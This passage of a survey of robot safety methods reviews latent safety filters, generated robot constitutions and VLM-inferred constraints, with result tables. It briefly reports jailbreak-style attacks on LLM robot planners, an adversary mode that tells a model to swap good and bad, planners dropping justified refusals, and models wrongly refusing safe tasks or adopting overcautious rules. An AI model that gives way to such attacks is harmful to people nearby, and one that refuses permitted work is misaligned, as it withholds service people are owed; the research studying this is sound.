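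The researchers simulated three tasks with nominal controllers that ignored the constraints. In Safe Grab, the arm moves a block to a goal and must avoid one or two named objects out of three. In Safe Wipe, it wipes up dirt among the same objects. In Stack Blocks, the text names the next block to grasp, while the nominal controller always reaches for a wrong one first. The comparison was a set of separate filters, each trained for one object or block. These are the results for filters that used camera images, with 50 scenes per task:

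| Task and measure | No filter | Separate filters | One shared filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Grab: runs with a collision | 76% | 56% | 46% |
| Safe Grab: block reaches goal | 100% | 54% | 40% |
| Safe Wipe: runs with a collision | 84% | 58% | 72% |
| Safe Wipe: dirt removed | 62% | 6% | 6% |
| Three blocks: only correct blocks grasped | 0% | 74% | 80% |
| Three blocks: stack completed | 0% | 34% | 52% |
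| Four blocks: only correct blocks grasped | 0% | 50% | 64% |
| Four blocks: stack completed | 0% | 2% | 0% |

The shared filter did best with the blocks, probably because the constraints differ only in which block they refer to, so training on one helps with the others. In Safe Wipe, it prevented few collisions and let the robot do almost none of the cleaning. Poor vision only partly explains this, because when the filters received exact object positions instead of images, the separate ones reduced collisions to 18%, but the shared one only to 48%.

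To test whether the text made a difference, the researchers had the nominal controller steer towards either an object named in the text or one it did not mention. In Safe Grab, the arm touched named objects in 26% of runs and unmentioned ones in 74%, so the filter was not simply avoiding everything. For objects not seen in training, the figures were 52% and 60%. With about 50 runs per test, that gap of 8 percentage points could easily be due to chance. In Safe Wipe, the gap shrank less, from 18 points to 14.

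With three blocks, the arm grasped only correct blocks in 82% of runs, whether or not the block colours were new. With four blocks, new colours reduced that share from 64% to 44%. When the text referred to a "cube" but gave the colour of a cylinder, the arm still grasped correctly in 64% of runs. This helps if the user chose the wrong word, but a safety constraint that refers to a missing object may also mean the robot is in the wrong place.

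All these constraints are of the form "avoid this object" or "grasp that block", and Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that the filter does not generalise to other types. In training, they also defined every failure by a distance that the simulator supplied. The experiments therefore show that one filter can handle several text constraints, but not that it can handle one about spilling, which would require something to recognise spills during training. They tested eleven VLMs on the related task of detecting whether the robot had disturbed a named object. The most accurate model overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, found 56% of the failures, and two models found none.

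### Failures missing from the data

A world model may predict nonsense when an action leads to a situation missing from its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car that drives into a forbidden area the training data doesn't include. The world model predicts that the car will suddenly reappear in a safe place, so the safety filter that relies on it accepts the action.

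They solve this by treating unfamiliar situations as failures. They train several networks to predict the next latent state. The networks' predictions match on familiar transitions and tend to differ on unfamiliar ones, so the difference serves as a measure of uncertainty, u. The new margin function is min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}, where κ is a positive scaling factor. It is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if u exceeds the limit ε. The researchers choose ε so that the filter rarely flags familiar recordings.

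In a simulation, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one:

| Filter | Pulled out safely | Failed | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Ordinary latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| With uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The uncertainty-aware filter reduced failures by a third compared with the ordinary one, but it intervened about five times as often. The researchers also assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no new visual distractions appear. Neither is guaranteed in a hospital, where new Christmas decorations on a ward might cause such a filter to stop the robot repeatedly.

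The approach is still useful because a hospital cannot stage collisions with patients the way researchers can spill sweets 150 times. Injury reports describe such accidents in words, but a world model needs images and motor commands.

### Failures the robot cannot see

More recordings don't help if the camera can't detect the relevant fact, such as whether a glass is hot. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had an arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. In 17 of 20 trials, a filter using an ordinary camera failed to lift the pan before the wax overheated. With a thermal camera added, it succeeded every time. In *Safe-Night VLA* (2026), thermal images also let a robot distinguish real objects from their reflections in a mirror, which do not reproduce the objects' heat patterns.

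The thermal camera may be needed only during training. The researchers also trained a world model to predict thermal images from ordinary ones. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but earlier than necessary and at less consistent temperatures. The model had apparently learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but it couldn't measure the temperature.

In a second experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. A camera shows a spill once it happens, but not whether the bottle is full. With images alone, the world model predicted that a spill was unlikely for over half of the movements that caused one. The researchers then made the filter stricter, using 50 recorded spills to set its threshold. The spill rate for full bottles fell to 14%, but the filter allowed only 18% of harmless movements with an empty bottle. With a touch sensor in the gripper, the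 spill rate was the same and the filter allowed 60% of the harmless movements.

Even an obstacle in plain view can disappear in the encoder. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, simulated a ball in a maze with a block that changed position between runs. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was, so that the same action was dangerous in one and safe in the other. They then compared three ways of using images labelled safe or unsafe:

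| Use of the safety labels | Pairs judged correctly | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier on a finished world model | 0% | 15% | 30% | 39% |
| Train the world model itself | 10% | 12% | 32% | 32% |
| Train a separate encoder for the filter | 86% | 3% | 16% | 72% |

The first design, which the Skittles filter also used with a different encoder, discarded the block entirely. A world model can learn to predict its own next latent state well without representing everything that matters for safety. With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter, but there was somewhat more contact with the walls than with the other two designs. These results come from one maze and one world model.

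The researchers had set all three filters to accept about 2% of dangerous actions, and all three met this target on the test data. The first met it despite accepting 15% of the actions made dangerous by the block, because most dangers came from the fixed walls, which it could infer from the ball's position. A hospital that checks only a filter's overall error rate could similarly miss a high error rate around wet-floor signs, so it needs a separate rate for each kind of hazard.

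## Generating written rule sets from data

A language model can turn injury reports into the written rules of a robot constitution, even though a latent safety filter cannot learn from these reports because they contain no images or motor commands. It can also write such rules from pictures of hazards.

The most famous written rules for robots are Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, published in 1942. The first forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. For decades, engineers had no way to program such a rule into a machine. Now they can put it in the prompt of a vision-language model (VLM) and ask whether an instruction violates it, so the harder problem is deciding what the rules should be.

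### From a photograph to a rule

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar et al., 2025) started with video frames that robots and people with head-mounted cameras recorded in homes and offices. The scenes were harmless, so the VLM Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed a change that would make each one hazardous, and an image generator applied it.

In one case, Gemini proposed adding a chainsaw to a picture of a table with a fruit bowl. It then wrote several contexts for the new picture, each with neutral, desirable and undesirable instructions. For a robot butler clearing the table, putting the chainsaw carefully in a drawer was desirable, and swinging it around was undesirable. For a construction robot demolishing a wooden structure, positioning the chainsaw to cut the table leg was desirable. In the same step, Gemini wrote rules to prevent the undesirable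 actions, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being."

Thousands of pictures produce too many rules, many of which overlap. A language model can shorten the list by identifying its main themes, summarising the rules for each theme and joining the summaries. This reduced 765 rules to 306. Another method, auto-merge, goes through the list and adds a rule to the constitution only if no existing rule covers it and it creates no ethical conflict.

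Merging rules loses detail. One auto-merged set of 32 rules doesn't mention chainsaws, though it does forbid putting non-compostable items in compost bins. One of its rules tells the robot to ensure that its actions are "safe and appropriate for the context", which leaves the whole decision to the model. Auto-merging also leaves some repetition. In a set of 64 rules, at least eleven tell the robot to report a problem or ask somebody for guidance.

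To apply a constitution, the engineer puts it in the prompt with a picture, a context and an instruction, and asks whether the instruction violates the constitution. In one test, the instruction was for a robot chef to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Gemini classified this as a violation of the rule on addressing hazards, especially fire, and its output suggested turning off the stove first.

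The second data source is a US surveillance system that collects injury reports from about 100 hospital emergency departments. The notes are short. One describes a 19-year-old man who grabbed a hot flat iron. Gemini used 338,265 cases from 2023 to write scenarios from the viewpoint of the injured person or someone nearby, with actions that would make the injury more or less likely. In one scenario, a school custodian has mopped a hallway just before students change classes, and the undesirable action is leaving without putting up warning signs. This helps the custodian, but a delivery robot needs to know what to do when it meets a sign, or when the custodian has forgotten to put one up.

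In the experiments, the rules for robots came from the pictures, and the injury scenarios supplied only test questions. The rules still improved agreement with people's judgements on the injury questions. Gemini's agreement rose from 89.7% without a constitution to 94.7% with six generated rules, and GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 90.6% to 93.2%. People had labelled only 163 instructions in this part of the test, so Gemini's gain amounts to roughly eight instructions.

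### Amending rules with counterexamples

Sermanet and colleagues search automatically for cases that a rule handles wrongly, in a process they call auto-amending:

1. A language model invents a situation in which following the rule would be wrong.
2. It amends the rule to handle that situation.
3. It repeats both steps until it finds no further counterexample or reaches a set number of passes.

Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human. A robot surgeon that followed this literally would refuse to do a life-saving operation, because surgery requires cutting the patient. The amendment replaces the ban with a duty to minimise harm, which permits the operation.

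The amended law is more sensible but harder to check. A program can detect whether a scalpel touches a patient, but applying "minimise harm" requires predicting what will happen with and without the operation. Repeated amendments tend to have this effect. One deliberately empty constitution started with an instruction for the robot to do what it thought it should do. After ten passes, it was over eight times as long but still named no hazards. The additions were instructions to consider long-term consequences, balance conflicting duties and aim for the least harmful outcome for everyone affected, including non-human life.

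### What the agreement scores measure

The researchers evaluated 339 constitutions on the first ASIMOV Benchmark, which they built from the same kinds of scenario. People labelled 1,140 instructions as desirable or undesirable. The model receives each instruction and its context, sometimes with a picture, and outputs whether the instruction violates the constitution. The score is the share of answers that match the human labels. The test involves no robot movement or task planning, and people may label an instruction undesirable for reasons other than safety.

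Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that many of the generated questions can be answered from the text alone. A model can reject "Grab the chainsaw and swing it around", for example, without seeing the image. Sermanet and colleagues therefore collected 159 more instructions by hand, such as "Place finger under this", for which the answer depends on the image. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao et al., 2026) argues more generally that tests of rule following and yes-or-no judgements do not adequately show whether a model makes safe decisions.

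The headline scores average two modes. In normal mode, the model simply answers the question. In adversary mode, the prompt tells it to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to follow its constitution strictly. This shows how much the rules themselves determine the answer when the model's own judgement is unreliable. These are the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal | Adversary | Average |
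|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws, amended 10 times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| "Do what a good person would do", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| Nine principles adapted from Anthropic | 559 | 86.4% | 69.8% | 78.1% |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 generated rules, amended 5 times | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
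| 128 generated rules, amended 10 times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Random answers scored 52.1% on average. Amending raised the score of the 32 generated rules from 68.7% to 80.6%, and the best constitution reached 84.3%. But amending made Asimov's laws worse, so an engineer can't assume that a longer, more nuanced version is better.

Most of the advantage over having no constitution comes from adversary mode. In normal mode, the best generated set beats the model without a constitution by only 4 percentage points, and the unamended set of 32 rules does worse than no constitution. The short rule about a good person does best. The comparison is slightly uneven because the model without a constitution answers a vaguer question, whether an instruction is undesirable. The 84.3% score is also the highest of 339 on the same questions, so it probably overstates how well that constitution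 would do on new ones.

Adversary mode is a useful test of whether the rules are complete, but it optimistically assumes that an attacker would tell the model to keep following its constitution, which a real attacker is unlikely to do.

### Short rules, long rules or none

The rule "Do what a good person would do" covers every situation in a hospital if the model knows what a good person would do. The rule "Do not exit the fenced area" still works when the model's idea of good is wrong, because following it doesn't require that judgement. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that this is why longer constitutions tend to do better in adversary mode.

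The best constitution is about as long as a short novel, which slows down every check, and a hospital's safety committee could not realistically review each sentence. A set of 32 rules, amended twice, scored 82.3% at a twenty-fourth of the length. That score may have been helped by the fact that both the rules and some of the test questions came from a language model's recollection of science fiction.

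Specific rules still need interpretation. In a live demonstration, the model correctly allowed a user to cut a banana and objected when a hand lay on the chopping board instead. Another time, it forbade cutting the banana because a rule protected fragile items. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that even people find it hard to interpret plain-language rules consistently. The right rule also depends on the place. One generated rule prohibited the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision. That would make a delivery robot nearly useless in most buildings, but a healthcare facility might want a person to supervise the robot at all times.

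Sermanet and colleagues give three reasons for a robot to use written rules, even though a model that can write these rules presumably already has the common sense behind them. First, a shared constitution applies the same standard to different models, including small, fast ones that may have less safety knowledge. Second, people can inspect it, and the model can cite the rule behind each refusal. Third, people can edit it without retraining anything.

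The first answer is plausible, but the experiments used two large models and no small ones. One of the tests also supports the objection. In it, Gemini checked seven dangerous driving commands that an attacker had obtained from another model. Gemini caught all seven with some constitutions, but it also caught all seven without one when it was prompted to reason step by step and reminded that the situation was real. Every command in this test was dangerous, so a checker that rejected everything would also have scored 100%.

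Being able to inspect and edit the rules is a stronger reason to generate them, as it is for writing constraints by hand, because it doesn't depend on a higher score. However, a well-written rule does not guarantee a stable decision. *Refusals That Bend* (Lin, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2026) found that a robot planner with a constitution in its prompt sometimes dropped a justified refusal when an ordinary, unrelated object appeared in the scene.

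### Which stored rules apply now

A hospital could accumulate hundreds of rules, but only a few would matter at any moment. Giving the planner all of them is risky. In the 2023 Safety Chip experiments, a planner with more than five constraints in its prompt never obeyed them all. The robot's software therefore needs to select the rules that apply to the current task and scene.

The usual way to find relevant rules is to search by meaning. A text encoder converts texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, and the program retrieves the rules whose lists are closest to that of the scene description. But a rule can be about the same things as the scene without applying to it. "Cover hot drinks before moving them" closely resembles "Move the cup of water", but it doesn't apply because the water is cold. "Keep liquids away from electronic devices" resembles the instruction less,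 but it applies if a laptop is next to the cup.

*Beyond Retrieval Relevance* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the relevance–applicability gap and shows it in driving. In one scene, the car ahead and to the right brakes suddenly for a pedestrian the camera can't see. A search based on keywords from the image picked up the crosswalk and returned rules about pedestrians, including one about a pedestrian lying in the road. With these rules, a VLM braked gently. The rule that applied was that if a vehicle brakes for no visible reason, something unseen may be crossing in front of it. With that rule, the VLM braked hard.

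Retrieving more rules doesn't solve the problem. When the keyword search returned 5 rules per scene, it found 18% of the applicable risk rules, and 11% of the returned rules applied. When it returned 16, it found 66% of the applicable risk rules, but only 8% of the returned rules applied.

Liu and colleagues instead write each rule as a list of conditions, about ten on average for the risk rules, and a logic program checks them against the objects, positions and speeds detected by the car's sensors. The planner's collision score was 90.3 out of 100 with this method, compared with 87.5 with the best search. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) uses a similar method for robots, in which a fire rule stays inactive until the scene record contains something flammable next to a heat source. Explicit conditions make it easy to see why a rule applied, but somebody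 has to supply them, and one missed object can keep the right rule inactive.

### The Constraint Space

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning*, train a program on examples to judge when a rule applies, so nobody has to write out the conditions. Their system is for robot arms working at tables and keeps its plain-language rules in a library called the Constraint Space.

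A VLM first describes the camera image in words, and the program adds the task to form a query. An encoder converts the query and every rule into lists of numbers. One small network then turns each rule into a point x in a space with 512 dimensions. Another turns the query into a boundary through that space, which it specifies with a list of numbers w and a single number b. The signed distance of a rule from the boundary is

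d = (x · w + b) / ‖w‖

The program selects every rule for which d is positive. The points are fixed, but the boundary between rules that apply and rules that don't changes with each query.

With two dimensions instead of 512, suppose the rule about electronic devices is at (1, 0.5) and the rule about hot drinks is at (0.2, −0.5). For cold water next to a laptop, the network might output w = (3, 4) and b = −2. For hot tea on an otherwise empty table, it might output w = (−4, −3) and b = 1. The distances are then:

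| Query | Keep liquids away from electronic devices | Cover hot drinks before moving them |
|---|---|---|
| Cold water, laptop nearby | 0.60 (applies) | −0.68 |
| Hot tea, no devices nearby | −0.90 | 0.34 (applies) |

The two networks learn from scenes in which people have marked the applicable rules. Most rules don't apply to most scenes, so a network could do well by rejecting every rule. To prevent this, the training gives more weight to applicable rules. If 3 of 93 rules apply, each of the three counts 30 times as much as each of the others.

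The planner, GPT-5.5, receives the task, the image and the selected rules, and writes a plan made up of simple actions such as "grasp" and "put". A second VLM, the Safety Inspector, checks the plan before the robot moves. If the plan fails, the inspector rebuilds the set of applicable rules by removing unsuitable ones and adding missing ones. The planner then tries again with the new set. The inspector also writes a corrected plan, but the robot never carries it out directly. After three failed inspections, the system calls a person for help.

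The selection step is still weak. Wu and colleagues trained it on 50 scenes and tested it with 150 queries about 50 new ones, using a library of 93 rules:

| Method | Applicable rules found | Selected rules that applied | Exactly the right set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search by meaning | 24.3% | 26.1% | 0% |
| Learned boundary | 37.5% | 40.2% | 2.7% |

The learned boundary is clearly better, but it misses more than 60% of the applicable rules and selects exactly the right set in only 4 of 150 cases.

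The researchers trained three versions of the inspector and tested them on 390 inspections from 30 new scenes. The best one made the right pass-or-fail decision 97.7% of the time. All three restored about 98% of the missing rules, but even the best produced exactly the expected correction for only 67% of the failed plans it caught. These figures do not separate safe plans that the inspector rejected from unsafe ones that it passed. Rejecting a safe plan causes a delay, but an unsafe plan that passes goes straight to the robot without the inspector rebuilding its rules.

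In another test, the selector and inspector started without any training on the task and learned from 50 scenes in five batches of ten. People judged the final plan both safe and complete in 3, 4, 2, 2 and 5 scenes in the successive batches. The last batch did best, but with ten scenes per batch, that could easily be due to chance or to easier scenes. In two demonstrations, a real robot moved a bottle out of the way before picking up a ball, and put away a pair of scissors before placing a roll of tape on a shelf.

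### Who checks a library that extends itself

When the inspector identifies a rule that the library lacks, the system can add it for future tasks. GPT-5.5 must first approve the correction, but the same model also describes the scenes and writes the plans. If it tends to overlook a hazard, it may do so in all three roles. It also reviews the correction only in the scene that prompted it, so it can approve a rule that works there but causes problems in other scenes. The system never deletes rules, so if the inspector added the rule about door handles, the selector might learn to choose it less often, but it would stay in the library.

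In an example from *AIR* (2026), a simulated robot pours coffee onto a switched-on television. The AIR system has the robot turn off the power and clean up, then writes a rule to prevent similar accidents. The incident clearly justifies the rule, but the system can write it only after something has gone wrong. *RePolicy* (2026), which concerns software agents, pays more attention to the rule library as a whole. It compares the safety policies with all the recorded cases, adds a policy only for a distinct kind of operation, and merges policies that overlap.

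Sermanet and colleagues want people to review a constitution before anyone uses it and to have the final say. That is feasible for 32 rules, but harder for a library that can grow after any task. A hospital could make review manageable by storing each new rule with the scene that led to it and testing the rule on records of past deliveries. A person would then decide whether to keep it. The rule about door handles would stand out in this test because it would have stopped every delivery in which the robot had to open a door by itself.

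## Inferring constraints from what the robot sees

A rule library helps only if it already contains a rule for the scene in front of the robot. A language model or VLM can instead infer the constraints for a particular room from a general instruction, such as "avoid potentially hazardous areas". This removes the need to write a rule about wet-floor signs, for example, but the robot then acts on a constraint that nobody has checked.

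Three systems infer constraints from what the robot sees. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) restricts a robot arm's movements according to what the arm is holding. RoboGuard, described in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025), checks a language model's plans. CORE, by some of the same researchers, divides the camera image into regions that a mobile robot may enter and regions it may not.

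| | Brunke and colleagues | RoboGuard | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | Names of the objects in a 3D map and of the object in the gripper | General rules and a list of places and objects | A camera image and general instructions |
| What it outputs | Unsafe positions, need for caution, limits on rotation | Temporal logic formulas about actions | Safe and unsafe regions |
| What the constraints restrict | Motor commands | The planner's list of actions | Motor commands |
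| When the model runs | Before the arm moves | When the planner proposes a plan | About every four seconds |

### A cup of water above a laptop

A robot arm can safely carry a dry sponge over a laptop, but a cup of water might spill on it. The space above the laptop is empty in both cases, so a collision filter treats the two motions alike.

The system that Brunke and colleagues built first makes a 3D map from 50 to 200 colour and depth images. Neural networks outline each object and give it the closest name from a fixed list of categories. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, then answers three kinds of question about the held object and each object in the map:

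- **Position:** Is it unsafe to hold the first object above, under or around the second? There are 12 such relations in all.
- **Behaviour:** Should the arm approach the second object with extra caution?
- **Pose:** May the gripper rotate freely?

For the water and the laptop, the answers are that the space above the laptop is unsafe, that the arm should be cautious, and that it should not tilt the cup. A program extends the laptop's shape upwards beyond the arm's reach, and a CBF filter keeps the gripper out of this column. Caution lowers the speed at which the gripper may approach the column's boundary, to a quarter of the usual limit in one demonstration. The filter only penalises tilting, because a strict limit could leave it with no permitted command. This means the filter does not guarantee that the cup stays upright, which is the rule that most directly prevents a spill.

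In the main experiment, a person steered the arm along 40 paths for each method. These are some of the results, as the share of time during which the arm violated a constraint:

| Held object and scene | No filter | Collision filter | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry sponge, books | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Cup of water, books | 70% | 65% | 0% |
| Cup of water, laptop and books | 59% | 42% | 0% |
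| Lit candle, balloons and paper towel | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The researchers counted violations of the constraints that the system itself had generated, so the zeros in the last column do not rule out hazards that GPT-4o overlooked.

A separate test compared GPT-4o's answers with more than 50 reference constraints. When a single prompt asked for all the constraints in a scene, GPT-4o found 78% of those in the reference, but only 29% of the constraints it listed were in the reference. Asking about one relation at a time raised these figures to 99% and 60%, which still left four in ten of its constraints unnecessary. The researchers adjusted the prompt until it did well enough on this dataset, so it may do worse on new scenes. The method also needs many queries. A table with 17 objects, as in one demonstration, requires 204 questions about position alone, and the system asks each one several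 times and takes the majority answer.

The unnecessary constraints did not obviously slow people down. In a small user study, people steering the arm to move a bottle completed 132 transports per hour with the filter and 120 without it. They violated constraints 5% of the time without the filter and 0% with it. In a real kitchen, the filter stopped learned policies from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a spray can on a stove.

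In all these scenes, only the arm and what it carried moved. GPT-4o also received only object names and a short description of the scene, so it could not tell from the name "cup" whether the cup was full.

### From general rules to limits on a plan

RoboGuard deals with actions such as "go to the east corridor" and leaves the details of motion to other software. An engineer gives it general rules in advance and describes the functions the planner can call. The experiments used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. As the robot explores, its mapping software maintains a scene graph that lists places and objects, which places connect, and what the robot can reach from each place.

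A language model then works through the rules one by one. If the graph contains a wet-floor sign in the east corridor, the model can apply the third rule and write G ¬goto(east_corridor), meaning "never go to the east corridor". The program joins the formulas for all the rules with "and".

The researchers call this model the "root of trust" because it never receives the user's request, so a user can't prompt it to drop a rule. In the experiments, both this model and the planner were GPT-4o, so it was no more knowledgeable than the planner.

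A monitor like Safety Chip's then checks the plan against the formulas. If the plan passes, the robot may carry it out. Ravichandran and colleagues write that if the plan fails, RoboGuard keeps as much of it as safety allows, but their printed algorithm returns either the whole plan or the safety formula in its place. For the delivery robot, that formula rules out the east corridor without giving another route to the laboratory, so the planner would have to find one.

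RoboGuard's final plan provably satisfies the formulas, whatever the planner proposes, so its failures come from missing or wrong formulas. Some involved objects with two uses, such as a hammer, which can be a tool or a weapon. The user's request might show which use is intended, but RoboGuard withholds it from the trusted model to protect the model from deception.

The evaluation focused on malicious requests. When given the most effective type, the planner alone produced unsafe plans in 92.3% of simulated cases, and RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%. When attackers had full access to RoboGuard's internal state, the rate was 5.2%. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful requests.

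RoboGuard also allowed every harmless task, both in simulation and on the real robot. But there were only ten of these, all finding objects or inspecting safe areas, so they provide little evidence about how often it would block an ordinary delivery. The malicious requests also don't show how often it would catch an honest mistake, such as a shortcut across a wet floor.

Both stages depend on the scene graph. In one trial the graph was empty at first, so no formula forbade driving into a person. RoboGuard added such a formula when the mapping software detected a person, but it could not have protected anyone the software missed.

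### CORE's four predicates

CORE needs no map and no list of specific rules. Its VLM receives the current camera image and a standing prompt that describes five things to look for: solid obstacles, signs of danger, people or things that need space, barriers, and surfaces meant for travel. The prompt doesn't mention wet floors or cones. The VLM describes safe and unsafe regions with four predicates:

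- **ON(floor)** means the surface itself. Surfaces meant for travel are safe, and others, such as the grass beside a path, are unsafe.
- **NEAR(table)** marks a solid object as a collision risk.
- **AROUND(wet_floor_sign)** covers the area around a sign of danger or a person.
- **BETWEEN(traffic_cone)** covers the gaps between objects of one kind. They are unsafe if the objects form a line, curve or ring that blocks a path, and safe if the objects are merely scattered or the gap is an intended way through.

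The first two columns below show suitable outputs for the delivery robot's wet-floor sign and line of cones. The third summarises an actual output from a simulated hospital, where the VLM missed a wet-floor sign visible in the image.

| Part of the output | Wet-floor sign | Line of cones | Missed sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | The floor near the sign may be slippery | The cones close the passage | The trash can and table are obstacles, and there are no hazards |
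| Objects and surfaces | floor, wet_floor_sign | floor, traffic_cone | floor, trash_can, table |
| Unsafe regions | NEAR(wet_floor_sign), AROUND(wet_floor_sign) | NEAR(traffic_cone), BETWEEN(traffic_cone) | NEAR(trash_can), NEAR(table) |
| Safe regions | ON(floor) | ON(floor) | ON(floor) |

CORE subtracts the unsafe regions from the safe ones. This leaves the floor away from the sign in the first case, but it leaves the wet floor open to the robot in the third. The third output looks correct because its justification fits the list of objects, and only the image shows that the list is incomplete. Other components then find the regions in the image, place them on a map and enforce the constraints with a CBF.

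If a cleaner has lined up spare cones along a corridor wall, BETWEEN lets the VLM leave the corridor open, provided the VLM recognises that the cones do not block the way. The hand-written rule about rows of cones does not allow this.

### How often CORE was right

Ravichandran and colleagues tested CORE on twelve simulated tasks in a warehouse, a hospital and a residential area, running each task five times. In six tasks, the nominal controller steered the robot towards a violation, such as crossing a line of cones, approaching a working forklift or driving into the area around a wet-floor sign. In the other six, the controller's route was safe and the filter did not need to intervene.

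The experiments compared CORE with three alternatives. The first received the true constraints in advance. The second used constraints that a language model had written from the same general instructions before the robot set off, without seeing the environment. The third only avoided obstacles.

| Method | Correct, all 60 runs | Safe tasks completed | Violations prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| True constraints supplied | 98.3% | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
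| CORE | 95.0% | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Constraints fixed beforehand | 55.0% | 28 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 50.0% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The third row is the best evidence for inferring constraints on the spot. The rules fixed beforehand were generic, such as "avoid hazard indicators", and worked only in obvious cases like prominent warning signs. CORE did almost as well as the version with the true constraints, and the difference of two runs could be due to chance. CORE recognised two hazards too late. One was the missed wet-floor sign, and the other four runs of that task went well.

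The overall percentages depend on the even split between safe and unsafe tasks. Suppose a hospital robot makes 100 trips a day and its nominal controller steers it toward a hazard on two of them. At the rates in the table, obstacle avoidance alone would be right on 98 trips but miss both hazards. CORE would be right on about 97, needlessly obstructing about three trips a day and missing a hazard about once a week. These rates come from very few runs, but they show why a hospital needs separate figures for missed hazards and needless interventions.

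CORE did somewhat worse on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, in a laboratory with people, desks and hazard signs. It was right in 26 of 30 runs (86.6%), with two failures each on safe and unsafe tasks. In one of the failed runs, the VLM's constraint was too cautious and blocked a safe route. In the other three, the system either missed an object or put a constraint in the wrong place.

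CORE used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google that the researchers compressed to run on modest hardware. They also compared several open models on 100 images and removed parts of the prompt:

| Model | Safe regions correct | Unsafe regions correct | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 91% | 85% | 4.1 s |
| – without instructions for using the predicates | 90% | 80% | 4.1 s |
| – without written reasoning | 61% | 77% | 2.8 s |
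| Gemma 3 12B | 83% | 67% | 2.2 s |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 77% | 73% | 26.6 s |
| Llava 34B | 49% | 56% | 6.0 s |
| Llava 13B | 0% | 0% | 2.7 s |

The robot may drive into a hazard if the VLM leaves out an unsafe region, and it has nowhere to go if the VLM leaves out a safe one, such as the floor. Removing the written reasoning hurt the identification of safe regions most, so the main effect would probably be that the robot stops without cause. In RoboGuard's office tests, removing written reasoning also raised the share of malicious requests that succeeded from 4.3% to 12.8%. But more reasoning did not always help, since Qwen3-VL reasoned for much longer than Gemma 3 27B and was less accurate.

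Speed also matters, because a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels about 4 metres while Gemma 3 27B processes one image, and nearly 27 metres while Qwen3-VL does. Llava 13B was fast enough, but it never produced output in the required format.

### Tests with stronger models

Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o are far behind the best models of late 2026, so the error rates of all three systems are a poor guide to what is possible now. Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues (2026) report a newer test in *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety*. They object that the language model in Brunke and colleagues' arm system works from object names alone, and that CORE ignores the robot's task. A delivery robot carrying an open container of liquid should avoid a rough patch of floor that it could cross with sealed boxes, but CORE's VLM receives the same input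 in both cases.

Their own system, also for a robot arm, gives a VLM the image and the task. The VLM can refuse a task that no choice of path would make safe, such as heating a metal cup in a microwave. Otherwise, it names pairs of objects and a relation to avoid, such as keeping the coffee from passing above the laptop. It does this by calling functions from a fixed set, which has five relations. The researchers compared these functions with a plain prompt:

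| Model | Hazards missed, plain prompt | Hazards missed, functions | Wrongly refused, plain prompt | Wrongly refused, functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.0% | 7.5% | 79.8% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.9% | 60.3% | 25.6% | 9.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.0% | 23.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini ER 2 | 13.2% | 41.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.7% | 23.6% | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6 | 2.5% | 3.8% | 0% | 0% |
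| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6.3% | 10.8% | 0% | 1.6% |

With a plain prompt, the strongest models missed far fewer hazards than GPT-4o. The fixed functions helped GPT-4o a lot but made four of the other models miss more hazards, perhaps because five relations can't express everything those models recognised. A model that misses few hazards can still raise many false alarms. Fable 5.1 missed only 6.3% with a plain prompt, but its combined score for completeness and accuracy was 77.6%, which implies about a third of the hazards it listed were not in the reference.

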